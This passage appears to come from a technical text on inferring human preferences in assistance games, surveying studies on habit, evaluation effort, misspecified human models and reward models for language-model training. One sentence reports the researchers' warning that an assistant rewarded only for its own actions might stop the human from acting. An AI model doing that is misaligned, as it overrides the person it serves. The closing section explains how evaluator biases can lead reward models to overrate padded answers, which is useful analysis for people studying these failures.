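In the breakfast example with κ = 1, habit adds log 9, or 2.20, to the apparent value of toast relative to porridge. The robot infers that she prefers toast by 1.20 and serves it every day. This is worse for her than choosing for herself, since she would have had porridge 23 per cent of the time. Watching her for longer makes the robot more certain of the 1.20. The error is 2.20/κ whatever the true difference in value, so it reverses the ranking only when the true difference is smaller than that. At κ = 3 the robot correctly infers that she prefers porridge, but by 0.27 instead of 1.

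In the paperclips game, this error can make the robot worse than one that ignores the human. Suppose the human is literal, κ is 1, and her default is to make two paperclips 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two batches 5 per cent of the time. Averaged over θ, she makes two paperclips 87 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes she has no habit responds to two paperclips by making ninety more. Its output is worth 49.3 on average, compared with 50 if it always made the even mix.

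A robot that knows the human's habit learns very little when she makes her habitual two paperclips. The mean of its belief rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, so it makes fifty paperclips and fifty staples. It learns a lot when she departs from her habit. Even if she makes one of each, the mean falls to 0.37, and the robot should then make ninety staples. Its output is worth 51.7 on average, less than the 55.6 for a robot working with an equally noisy human who has no habit, because the robot can infer little about what she wants from her habitual choice.

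The habit matters this much because the rewards she is comparing differ so little. Its odds of 18 to 1 have the same effect as a reward difference of log 18, or 2.9 units, at κ = 1, while the rewards of her own three batches never differ by more than 2. The differences are far larger if she counts the pair's whole output and the robot follows her lead. At θ = 0.3, for instance, two staples then lead to a total of 64.4 and two paperclips to 27.6, so the habit has almost no effect. A human who understands how the robot will respond can therefore still teach it, as long as the gain from teaching outweighs the effort. The planning method of Malik and colleagues also still applies if the robot knows q, since q(a) multiplies the exponential in her choice rule.

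When a human makes a sequence of decisions, an observer can mistake avoiding the effort of leaving a default for pursuing a different goal. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a captain who can sail to port A, worth 10, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1. Entering shark-infested water loses 100, and the route to A requires precise steering. A captain under heavy mental load sails to B. Standard IRL searches for rewards that would make this behaviour optimal. The captain's true rewards would not, so standard IRL cannot recover them, however many voyages it observes.

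This can happen in the sequential model of Ortega and colleagues, which subtracts an effort penalty for departing from the default at each step. Suppose the route to A has ten turns, and at each one the captain's default is to steer into the sharks half the time. With κ = 1, the penalty for getting one turn right is log 2, or 0.69. At the entrance, A is therefore worth only 10 − 6.9 = 3.1, while B is still worth 5 if the default is enough to reach it. A captain who is equally likely by default to head for either port chooses B 87 per cent of the time. This captain usually avoids A because of the concentration the route requires, even though they would almost never hit the sharks on the way.

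Habits can still be evidence of what a person prefers. Ortega and colleagues interpret the default as prior knowledge about which choices are good, and a person who has eaten toast for years may have started because she liked it. Inferring preferences from a habit goes wrong when the habit has another source, such as an earlier job, a different goal or what the shop had in stock.

### Telling habit and preference apart

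The log-odds that she picks porridge are κ times her preference for it plus the log of its default odds. In the example, this is 1 − 2.20 = −1.20. An observer who watches only one kind of breakfast can learn this sum but not the two terms separately.

Paying her a known amount to eat porridge reveals κ, which measures how strongly she responds to reward, but her original preference and her habit still enter the log-odds only as a sum. Multiplying the stakes separates them. If she chooses one breakfast for the whole week, porridge is worth 7 more instead of 1, and the log-odds rise to 7 − 2.20 = 4.80. The six extra days raise the log-odds by 6, so preference contributes 1 per day and habit must account for the −2.20.

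Changing the default also works. In a hotel where she has no breakfast habit, she picks porridge 73 per cent of the time, which reflects her preference alone. Hurrying her instead brings κ close to zero, so her choices show the default, which the robot can then subtract from what she does when she has time to think.

Each method relies on the robot knowing what changed between the situations and what stayed the same. If she also cares less about food when travelling, or her habit is weaker when she orders for a week, the subtraction gives the wrong answer. Observing many similar mornings doesn't help, because the habit and the preference are the same in each.

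### A default learned from recordings

In most tasks nobody can write down q, so Laidlaw and colleagues learned it from recordings of people building houses in Minecraft. Their game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the goal, which appears as a transparent blueprint. The pair gains a point when either player correctly places or removes a block, and loses a point when either does so incorrectly. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20.

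Five people built houses in 18 recorded sessions. They worked alone in half the sessions and had help in the rest from an experienced player who did not see the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight simulated humans. Two were the reward-maximising builders described earlier, one trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and the other with AlphaZero, both standard algorithms. The PPO builder also received a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes it roughly a quantal-response human. Three were neural networks trained to predict people's next actions, one on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. The last three used piKL, a method that Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make game-playing programs strong and human-like.

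A piKL builder starts from one of the imitation networks and improves on it by search. It simulates many sequences of actions, and at each point it tries the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · q(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average reward the search has found after action a, and q(a) is the probability the imitation network gives to a. N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, and N(a) is the number of those that tried a. The search begins with what a person would usually do. The bonus for an action shrinks each time the search tries it, so reward gradually counts for more. Grill and colleagues showed earlier that such a search approximately maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from q, which is the trade-off a prior-anchored human makes. A large c keeps the builder close to habit, as a small κ would.

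The table shows how well each model predicted the actions of people building alone, and how much of a house the model built on its own. Prediction loss is the average −log(probability) of the actions people took, so lower is better.

| Builder | Prediction loss | % built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
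| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 8 | 30 | 58 |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 10 | 40 | 71 |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 9 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 25 | 66 | 82 |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 26 | 74 | 92 |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 26 | 75 | 91 |
| People | – | 25 | 80 | 95 |

A loss of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15 per cent. The PPO builder's loss corresponds to a probability of about one in 200,000, which is worse than guessing at random among all the actions in the game. The imitation networks predicted single actions best but built far too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The piKL builders predicted nearly as well and worked at close to human speed.

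That match depended partly on tuning. With c at 10, the piKL builder based on all sessions finished 39 per cent of the house in three minutes, and its loss rose to 2.28. With c at 50, its loss fell to 1.91, but it finished only 21 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 because it came close to people on both measures. Still, the results suggest that habit and reward each explain something about how people build that the other doesn't.

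Unlike the breakfast habit, the default in this game depends on the goal. The imitation networks receive the blueprint as input, so q describes how people usually build a particular house. Even a purely habitual action therefore gives the assistant some information about the goal.

### Training the assistant and testing it with people

Once the simulated human is fixed, the assistant's task is to find a best response to that human, which proved hard for standard reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO to train assistants to help a simulated human based on imitation. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. After much tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that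 this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could act instead.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, suggests actions, and estimates future reward. A tree search uses these outputs to plan. With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. The pair finished 80 per cent of the house instead of 71 per cent.

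Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant for each of the eight simulated humans and tested every assistant with all eight, in 100 games per pairing. Assistants trained with piKL humans did best, both in how much of the house the pair finished and in how few actions the human needed. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero humans did worst. They conclude that modelling people as rational or quantal-response agents is a mistake.

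The evidence is strong against near-optimal models but weaker against quantal response. In three minutes, the PPO builder finished three times as much of the house as people did, so it was far too competent. The comparison did not include a quantal-response builder with its noise fitted to the players. The test also somewhat favoured the piKL assistants, because six of the eight simulated humans came from the same 18 sessions.

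For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant they had trained with the piKL human based on all sessions. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. They did not know which helper they had. They rated the expert 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness (±0.5, a 90 per cent confidence interval), the piKL-trained assistant 3.1, and the imitating assistant 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone, and were impressed by how well it learned from corrections.

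This shows that an assistant trained with a prior-anchored human model can help real people. It doesn't establish that the choice of human model was responsible, because the participants didn't work with any of the other seven assistants. The piKL human plans as though its partner will do nothing, so any teaching in its behaviour comes from the recordings. The assistant nevertheless learned to generalise from people's corrections.

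### Proposals that are hard to evaluate

A person's default can also be to refuse changes. A programmer may refuse a large rewrite of her code because checking it would take all afternoon, even if she would like the result. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model an assistant that suggests design changes, which a person accepts or refuses.

With only two responses, the prior-anchored formula gives odds of acceptance equal to the default odds times exp(κΔV), where ΔV is how much better she would find the new design. Zhu and colleagues assume that the default odds fall as the proposal moves further from the current design. If d is that distance and g(d) is a function that grows with it, the probability of acceptance is

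P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])),

where ρ (rho) measures how costly she finds evaluation. They base the assumption on older research in which people's bias towards the status quo grew with the size of the change, but the exact form is a modelling choice. A robot that overlooks the cost makes the same error as with breakfast. It takes ΔV − ρg(d) for the value of the change, and so mistakes difficulty for dislike.

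In their worked example, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, g(t) is t², and a proposal at distance t improves the design by t. She is most likely to accept a proposal at distance 1, with a probability of 62 per cent. At distance 2, the gain and the penalty for distance cancel, so the probability is 50 per cent. Beyond that, she is more likely to refuse than accept.

To learn ρ, the assistant should propose something further away than any of these. Zhu and colleagues measure what one response reveals about ρ by its Fisher information, which is high when a small change in ρ would noticeably change the response:

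I(t) = κ² g(t)² P(1 − P),

where P is the probability of acceptance at distance t. The factor P(1 − P) is largest when the response is a toss-up. The factor g(t)² keeps growing with distance, because ρ has little influence on how she responds to a small change. Where the response is a toss-up, the information is therefore still rising, and it peaks further out. They prove that the peak always lies where she is more likely to refuse than accept, provided that the cost of evaluation eventually outgrows the value of the change. In the example it is near distance 3, where she accepts only 17 per cent of the time. One response there carries three times as much information as at distance 2, and about 50 times as much as at distance 1.

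The calculation treats her preferences as known. If they aren't, a refusal is ambiguous. A person with ρ = 0.5 who values a change at 3, and a person with ρ = 0.25 who values it at 0.75, are equally likely to refuse it at distance 3. The assistant could tell them apart by offering an equally valuable change at distance 1. The first person would accept it 92 per cent of the time and the second person 62 per cent.

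Zhu and colleagues built a planner that looks two proposals ahead. For each proposal it considers both responses, updates its belief about her preferences, ρ and κ, and finds the best follow-up. They tested it only on simulated people who followed the formula exactly.

In one task the assistant had five proposals to lead the person down a short corridor and then to the end of whichever of four branches she wanted. At ρ = 0.3, the highest cost reported in detail, a planner that looked two proposals ahead succeeded in 51.5 per cent of 200 runs. A planner that used the same model but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5 per cent, and one that ignored the cost never succeeded. The goal was worth 9.5 but lay six steps away, so proposing it at once carried a cost of 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, and even a person who wanted it would accept only 21 per cent of the time. Splitting the route into two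 proposals of three steps each reduced the cost to 2.7 apiece, and she would accept the first 69 per cent of the time and the second 96 per cent. At ρ = 0.18 she could evaluate distant proposals easily enough that looking two proposals ahead gave no advantage.

A simpler planner did better still in this task, succeeding in 76.5 per cent of runs. It also looked two proposals ahead but didn't anticipate that the response to the first would change its belief. Zhu and colleagues explain that the assistant learns from real responses anyway, so anticipating them is partly redundant. That would explain why the two planners performed equally well, if they had, but not why the one that anticipates responses did 25 points worse.

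They therefore designed another task to isolate the value of anticipation. The assistant could make two proposals, and there were two possible goals, one worth 5 to the person and the other 4. It could first propose a less valuable intermediate step, which the person would probably refuse if it led towards the wrong goal. The full planner always tried such a step and reached the preferred goal in 81.5 per cent of runs, compared with 55.5 per cent for the planner that didn't anticipate learning. The average value of the outcome to the person rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was nearly as good.

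None of these scores includes the effort the person spends on deciding. By the measure that defines the prior-anchored human, that effort is equivalent to losing 0.36 units of value for the proposal at distance 3 in the worked example, compared with 0.12 at distance 1. The planner maximises only the value of the final design, so it takes into account the lost turn and what a refusal would reveal about her, but not her effort. If the shared reward included her effort, the assistant would have reason to test her limits less often.

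## What happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong

A robot that mistakes habit for preference, or impatience for indifference, has the wrong model of the person it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the robot can't correct its model from behaviour alone, however much it observes. What a person does depends both on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into actions, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.

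### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner p and a reward function R together explain a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π, one planner produces π whatever the reward, so every reward function can be part of an explanation of π. A robot that treats every planner as possible therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if it knows exactly what the human would do in every situation.

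In the paperclips game, a literal human with θ = 0.8 makes two paperclips. A perverse human with θ = 0.2, who makes the item she values less, also makes two paperclips. In general, a person who maximises R and a person who minimises −R act alike in every environment, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching them in a new one.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Consider someone who takes an umbrella whenever it rains. Three very short explanations fit everything she does:

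- She wants nothing, and her planner is a list of what she does in each situation.
- She earns 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and she maximises immediate reward.
- She loses 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and she minimises immediate reward.

A complete explanation of her behaviour is enough to generate it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. These three are only slightly longer than that description, so they are among the simplest explanations. A realistic explanation must also record how strong each of her biases is. Irrelevant numbers, for instance, influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic explanation longer, though they don't prove it. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the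 length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite. Both results assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short.

### What a few assumptions can do

The theorem applies to a robot that assumes nothing about people. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough for the robot to infer the rest. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't derive from behaviour.

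In the paperclips game, the robot needs only a weak assumption about the human's rationality to act on her choice. Suppose it gives probability q to her being perverse. After it sees her make two paperclips, the mean of its belief about θ is ¾(1 − q) + ¼q, or ¾ − q/2. Making ninety paperclips beats the even mix when this mean exceeds 5/9, so the robot should make ninety as long as q is below 7/18, or about 39 per cent. It can never learn q by watching her, but hardly anyone would put q that high.

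Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, look for assumptions that would let a robot learn subtler biases. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this isn't enough alone, because someone who maximises a reward R in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot knows what she wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, the robot learns how she plans from those tasks and uses this to infer what she wants in the others.

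Subtler biases are harder to rule out than perversity. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People recognise this as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A robot that assumes her errors are random can't tell whether she underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. A robot that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards may infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

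### Which errors each model tolerates

If some error is unavoidable, it matters how much harm it does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies which errors are harmless for a robot with unlimited data. The robot assumes one rule connecting rewards to behaviour while the person follows another, and it settles on a reward function that would produce her behaviour under the assumed rule. The table shows when that reward function is certain to be good enough, by two standards. The maximal-causal-entropy human, a relative of the quantal-response human, maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for varying her choices.

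| Robot assumes | Guaranteed to find the best policies | Guaranteed to rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if she is exactly as assumed | Never |
| Quantal response | If she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If she follows quantal response with any β |
| Maximal causal entropy | In cases with no simple description | If she follows the same rule with any α |

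The quantal-response model is therefore much safer than the optimal one. An error in β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred reward, without changing the ranking of policies. But β can still matter in an assistance game, as it did in the paperclips game, where the robot knew the scale of the rewards and saw the human make only one choice.

All of these guarantees also need the exact discount factor. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor γ′ when the person's is γ. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For someone who discounts at γ′, the additions cancel along any path, except for a constant that depends on where she starts. Her behaviour doesn't change, so the robot can't tell whether the additions belong in her reward function. For someone who discounts at γ, the additions change the reward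 for each arrival in s′ by (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′). If γ is 0.95, γ′ is 0.94 and Φ(s′) is 1,000, each arrival loses 10. The error can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be.

A wrong belief about how the world works causes similar trouble. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain or lose 1,000, so it is worth 0 to her on average. A robot that thinks the chance of the gain is 51 per cent puts the average at 20. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that both weaknesses should affect most models of behaviour.

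Skalse and Abate later measured the size of these errors, using a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition rule, no model that discounts exponentially can guarantee a distance below 0.5. If the observed policy is even slightly wrong, no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward can guarantee a distance below 1. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost identically to someone who very slightly prefers coffee to tea, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred preference.

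These results concern guarantees, which a single bad case can break. The bad cases often involve strange reward functions, such as the one with 1,000 in it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a robot might avoid the bad cases by considering fewer reward functions, as long as the true one is still among them. In the extreme case where only one transition ever earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so an error in it does no harm.

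### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether improving the model of the human reliably improves the inferred reward. In their analysis, the robot picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human's actual policy and the assumed one, and the robot's error by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true θ.

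In the worst case, the robot can make a large error even when its model of the person is almost right. For any task with continuous actions, any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a person whose policy is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every θ, but for whom the robot's error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance. Each observed action is this person's most likely one, so the result doesn't rely on unusual observations. The proof adds a spike of probability to her policy at each action the robot observed. When actions are continuous, a spike can be narrow enough to barely change her policy but still determine which θ fits best. A real person is unlikely to deviate from the model at exactly those actions.

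Hong and colleagues rule out such spikes by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount c everywhere. They then prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies,

where the average is over the states she visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The assumption implies, for example, that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. This sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

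The constant c can also be tiny. Suppose a quantal-response human with β = 1 chooses between two options whose values differ by θ, and picks the better one with probability p. The curvature is then p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1, so the guarantee is weakest for people who hardly ever err. If θ can be as large as 2, c is 0.105 and the multiplier 2/c is 19, but if θ can be as large as 10, the multiplier is about 44,000.

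Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. For a short-sighted person, it is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 9.1. A model that expects random choice from a person who always takes the same action has a divergence of only log 5, or 1.6. So the bound establishes that a small enough error in the discount factor is harmless, but it says little about errors of a realistic size.

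The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or risk lava to reach a goal of unknown, higher value. Hong and colleagues made the person increasingly short-sighted, or increasingly confident of not slipping. The error in the inferred value grew no faster than the divergence between the policies. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The robot had to infer the pad's location from how the simulated player flew.

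Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the imitated policy into the robot's near-optimal model, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is useful evidence that human errors aren't adversarial, but the test was easy. The robot had only one number to infer, and its model moved in a straight line towards the imitated policy, which defined the right answer.

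Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely true. They also object that two reward functions can be close in squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. Assuming a single best fit also excludes the additions built from Φ, which cause the trouble with discount factors. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many reward functions the robot considers. An assistance game with a few plausible values of θ is closer to the setting of Hong and colleagues, and one in which θ could be any reward function is closer to that of Skalse and Abate.

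### Irrationality that reveals more

When a robot models a person's biases correctly, those biases can help it learn what she wants. For example, the coffee drinker's occasional tea revealed how much she preferred coffee. Chan and colleagues found more examples in their study of irrational demonstrators, which simulated eight departures from optimal planning, including noise, three kinds of short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, and loss aversion. In the small random problems mentioned earlier, a robot with the right model could learn more from every departure except loss aversion, at some setting, than from an optimal person. Moderately strong optimism was the most informative.

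Their driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge into traffic, and the robot must work out which of four reward functions she has. These differ in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever her reward function. One who plans three or five steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot. On average, the robot gave the true reward function a probability of about 50 per cent after watching the driver who planned three steps ahead, 44 per cent with five steps and 25 per cent with seven, which is no better than guessing among the four.

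The driver who gives the robot more information also goes off the road. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. In the instructive demonstrations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human also gives up reward to teach the robot, but only as much as the lesson is worth.

The same biases greatly harmed the robot's inference when it treated them as noise. In the random problems and the driving task, a robot that assumed a quantal-response human often ended up with a worse belief about what she wanted than if it had ignored her. In one grid, it mistook a short-sighted person's impatience for indifference to a larger, more distant prize.

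An approximately right model was often enough. A robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that treated the human's errors as noise. So did a robot that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed look-ahead and a low discount factor. This seems to contradict the theorems on discount factors, but these robots chose among at most 64 reward functions in the random problems and 25 in the grid, which left little room for strange reward functions.

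### The better predictor can be the worse guide

Designers often choose a model of the human by how well it predicts what people do. Milli and Dragan give an example in which this method picks the wrong model. A person has one of two goals, θ₁ or θ₂, and chooses among three actions, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The data are nine observations of a goal and the action that followed. Two models differ only in the actions they predict for a person with goal θ₂.

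| Goal | Observed actions | Model 1: chances of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Model 2: chances of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | x₁ twice, x₂ once | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| θ₂ | x₂ twice, x₃ four times | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the nine actions gives (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ under Model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ under Model 2. Model 1 is the better predictor because its probability is four times as high.

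Now suppose the robot sees only the actions and has to infer the goals, starting from equal probabilities. Both models identify the goal with certainty after x₁ or x₃, so only the three observations of x₂ matter. Model 1 gives each goal a probability of ½ after x₂, so it gives the three true goals a joint probability of (½)³ = 1/8. Model 2 gives θ₁ a probability of 1/3 and θ₂ a probability of 2/3. One of the three observations came from θ₁ and two from θ₂, so the joint probability is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27. That is higher than 1/8, and Model 2 is the better guide to the goals. (The paper has an exponent of 3 in place of the 2, a slip that would reverse the result.)

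Bayes' rule explains how the two scores can disagree. For each observation,

P(x | θ) P(θ) = P(θ | x) P(x).

A model's score for predicting actions is therefore its score for inferring goals multiplied by its score for predicting actions when the goal is unknown, apart from a factor that is the same for every model. Model 1 is slightly worse at inferring goals but 4.7 times better at predicting actions when the goal is unknown, so its overall score for predicting actions is higher. A model can likewise improve that score by learning what people generally do, without learning anything about how their goals change what they do.

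The example also depends on a second error, the robot's belief that the two goals are equally common, when θ₂ occurs in six of the nine observations. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, while Model 2 exaggerates how often θ₂ leads to x₂, which happens to compensate for the robot's mistaken belief. If the robot starts with the true proportions of 1/3 and 2/3, Model 1 scores 4/27 and Model 2 scores 16/125, so the model that predicts behavior better also infers goals better. Improving one part of a robot's model can thus make its inferences worse if another part is still wrong. A designer who wants to know how well a model infers goals should test it directly on people whose goals are known.

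### False beliefs about how the world works

Some behaviour looks irrational only because the person is wrong about the facts. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people choose nearly optimally for the world as they imagine it. Their method uses a person's actions in tasks with known rewards to find beliefs about the effects of those actions that would make her choices sensible.

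Watching a person do one task isn't enough to learn what she believes her actions do. If the robot only sees her heading for one destination, it can explain everything by supposing that she thinks every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also require the effects she imagines to be ones that some action could really produce. In simulation, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of people with false beliefs, but succeeded once it used the beliefs their method had recovered. A version that tried to learn the rewards and beliefs together did much worse, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

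Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander with nine landing sites. Their flying was best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant used this belief to work out where a player expected each command to take the craft, then carried out whichever command would actually take it there. It didn't need to know where the player wanted to land.

Players made successful landings significantly more often with this help, and they crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also issued 84 commands a minute instead of 18. The study is good evidence that the correction helps, but weaker evidence that it identifies what people believe. A player with accurate beliefs but slow reactions might also fly as if the game were slower, and the same assistance might help her too.

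### Options the person never considered

A choice is evidence of preference only relative to the options the person rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes the packaging.

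Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to her preferring the flashy packet by 2 units and her preferring the cheap one by 2 units, and assumes quantal response with β = 1. After she buys the flashy packet once, the robot raises the probability that she prefers it to 88 per cent. The probability should still be 50 per cent, because she considered only the flashy packet. If she overlooks the cheap packet every week, the robot soon becomes almost certain that she prefers the flashy one.

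Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids, giving the robot and the person different lists of possible routes. In most cases the error made no difference to what the robot did. When both lists included the person's best route, a robot that left out some of her options tended to be overconfident, and one that added options tended to be underconfident. The greatest harm came when the best route was on the robot's list but not on hers, and she also had options that the robot had missed. In the extreme case, her choice looked to the robot like the worst possible one for her true reward, so it inferred nearly the opposite of what she wanted.

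They also prove that errors can cancel on average. This happens if a person would choose the same route from either list, and the case where she and the robot have each other's lists is equally likely. Every case in which the mistake hurts is then matched by one in which it helps by the same amount, so the expected loss is zero. Real errors are unlikely to be so balanced, because a robot with a complete list of options will more often assume that people considered options they overlooked than the reverse.

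One experiment used a more natural error. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The best route she considered crossed some lava, so the robot badly misjudged how much she minded it. It earned 0.67 less than a robot that knew which routes she had considered, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

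A robot can sometimes detect that its list of the person's options is wrong. If the person does something that isn't on the list, the list must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on some safe behaviour. This check doesn't detect options that are on the list but that the person hasn't considered.

### Learning the bias from data

Nobody can list every bias in advance, so a robot might learn from examples how people plan. Shah and colleagues tried this by training a neural network to imitate the human planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once the network is trained, the robot can infer a person's reward function by adjusting the reward input until the predicted policy matches what the person did.

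"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tested two ways of avoiding the impossibility result. One trained a neural network to model the person's planning on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in the remaining tasks. The other learned the planning model and the rewards together, but kept the model close to optimal planning. The simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, people who underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping, and people who could see only nearby rewards.

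Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues conclude that robots need something between pure learning and fixed assumptions, at least for the foreseeable future. The experiment dates from 2019, and the loss came from the networks rather than from the idea of learning the planner, so it is weak evidence about what much stronger networks could learn today. Stronger networks would still need the assumptions that avoid the impossibility result.

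### Comparisons that train language models

The most widely used model of human choice in current AI is quantal response with two options. To train a language model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They usually assume that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the quality of an answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with β absorbed into the scale of r. Developers fit a reward model, a network that estimates r, to many such choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

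Asking for comparisons removes one source of error, because the developer knows exactly which two options the evaluator saw, but most others remain. If evaluators favour longer answers out of habit, the reward model treats length as quality, just as the robot in the previous section treated a breakfast habit as a preference. Suppose each extra 100 words makes an answer 0.1 units worse, but habit adds 0.2 to its apparent value. The reward model then scores an answer with 1,000 words of padding 1 unit higher, although it is 1 unit worse. This is more serious than a mistake about a single choice, because the language model is trained to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

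An evaluator with false beliefs causes a similar error. If she thinks a piece of code works and it doesn't, her choice reflects the result she expected. The effort of checking matters too. In the 2026 model by Zhu, Katt and Kaski, people reject distant proposals partly because these are hard to evaluate. If evaluators compare answers in the same way, the reward model will give unfamiliar answers lower scores because they are hard to check.

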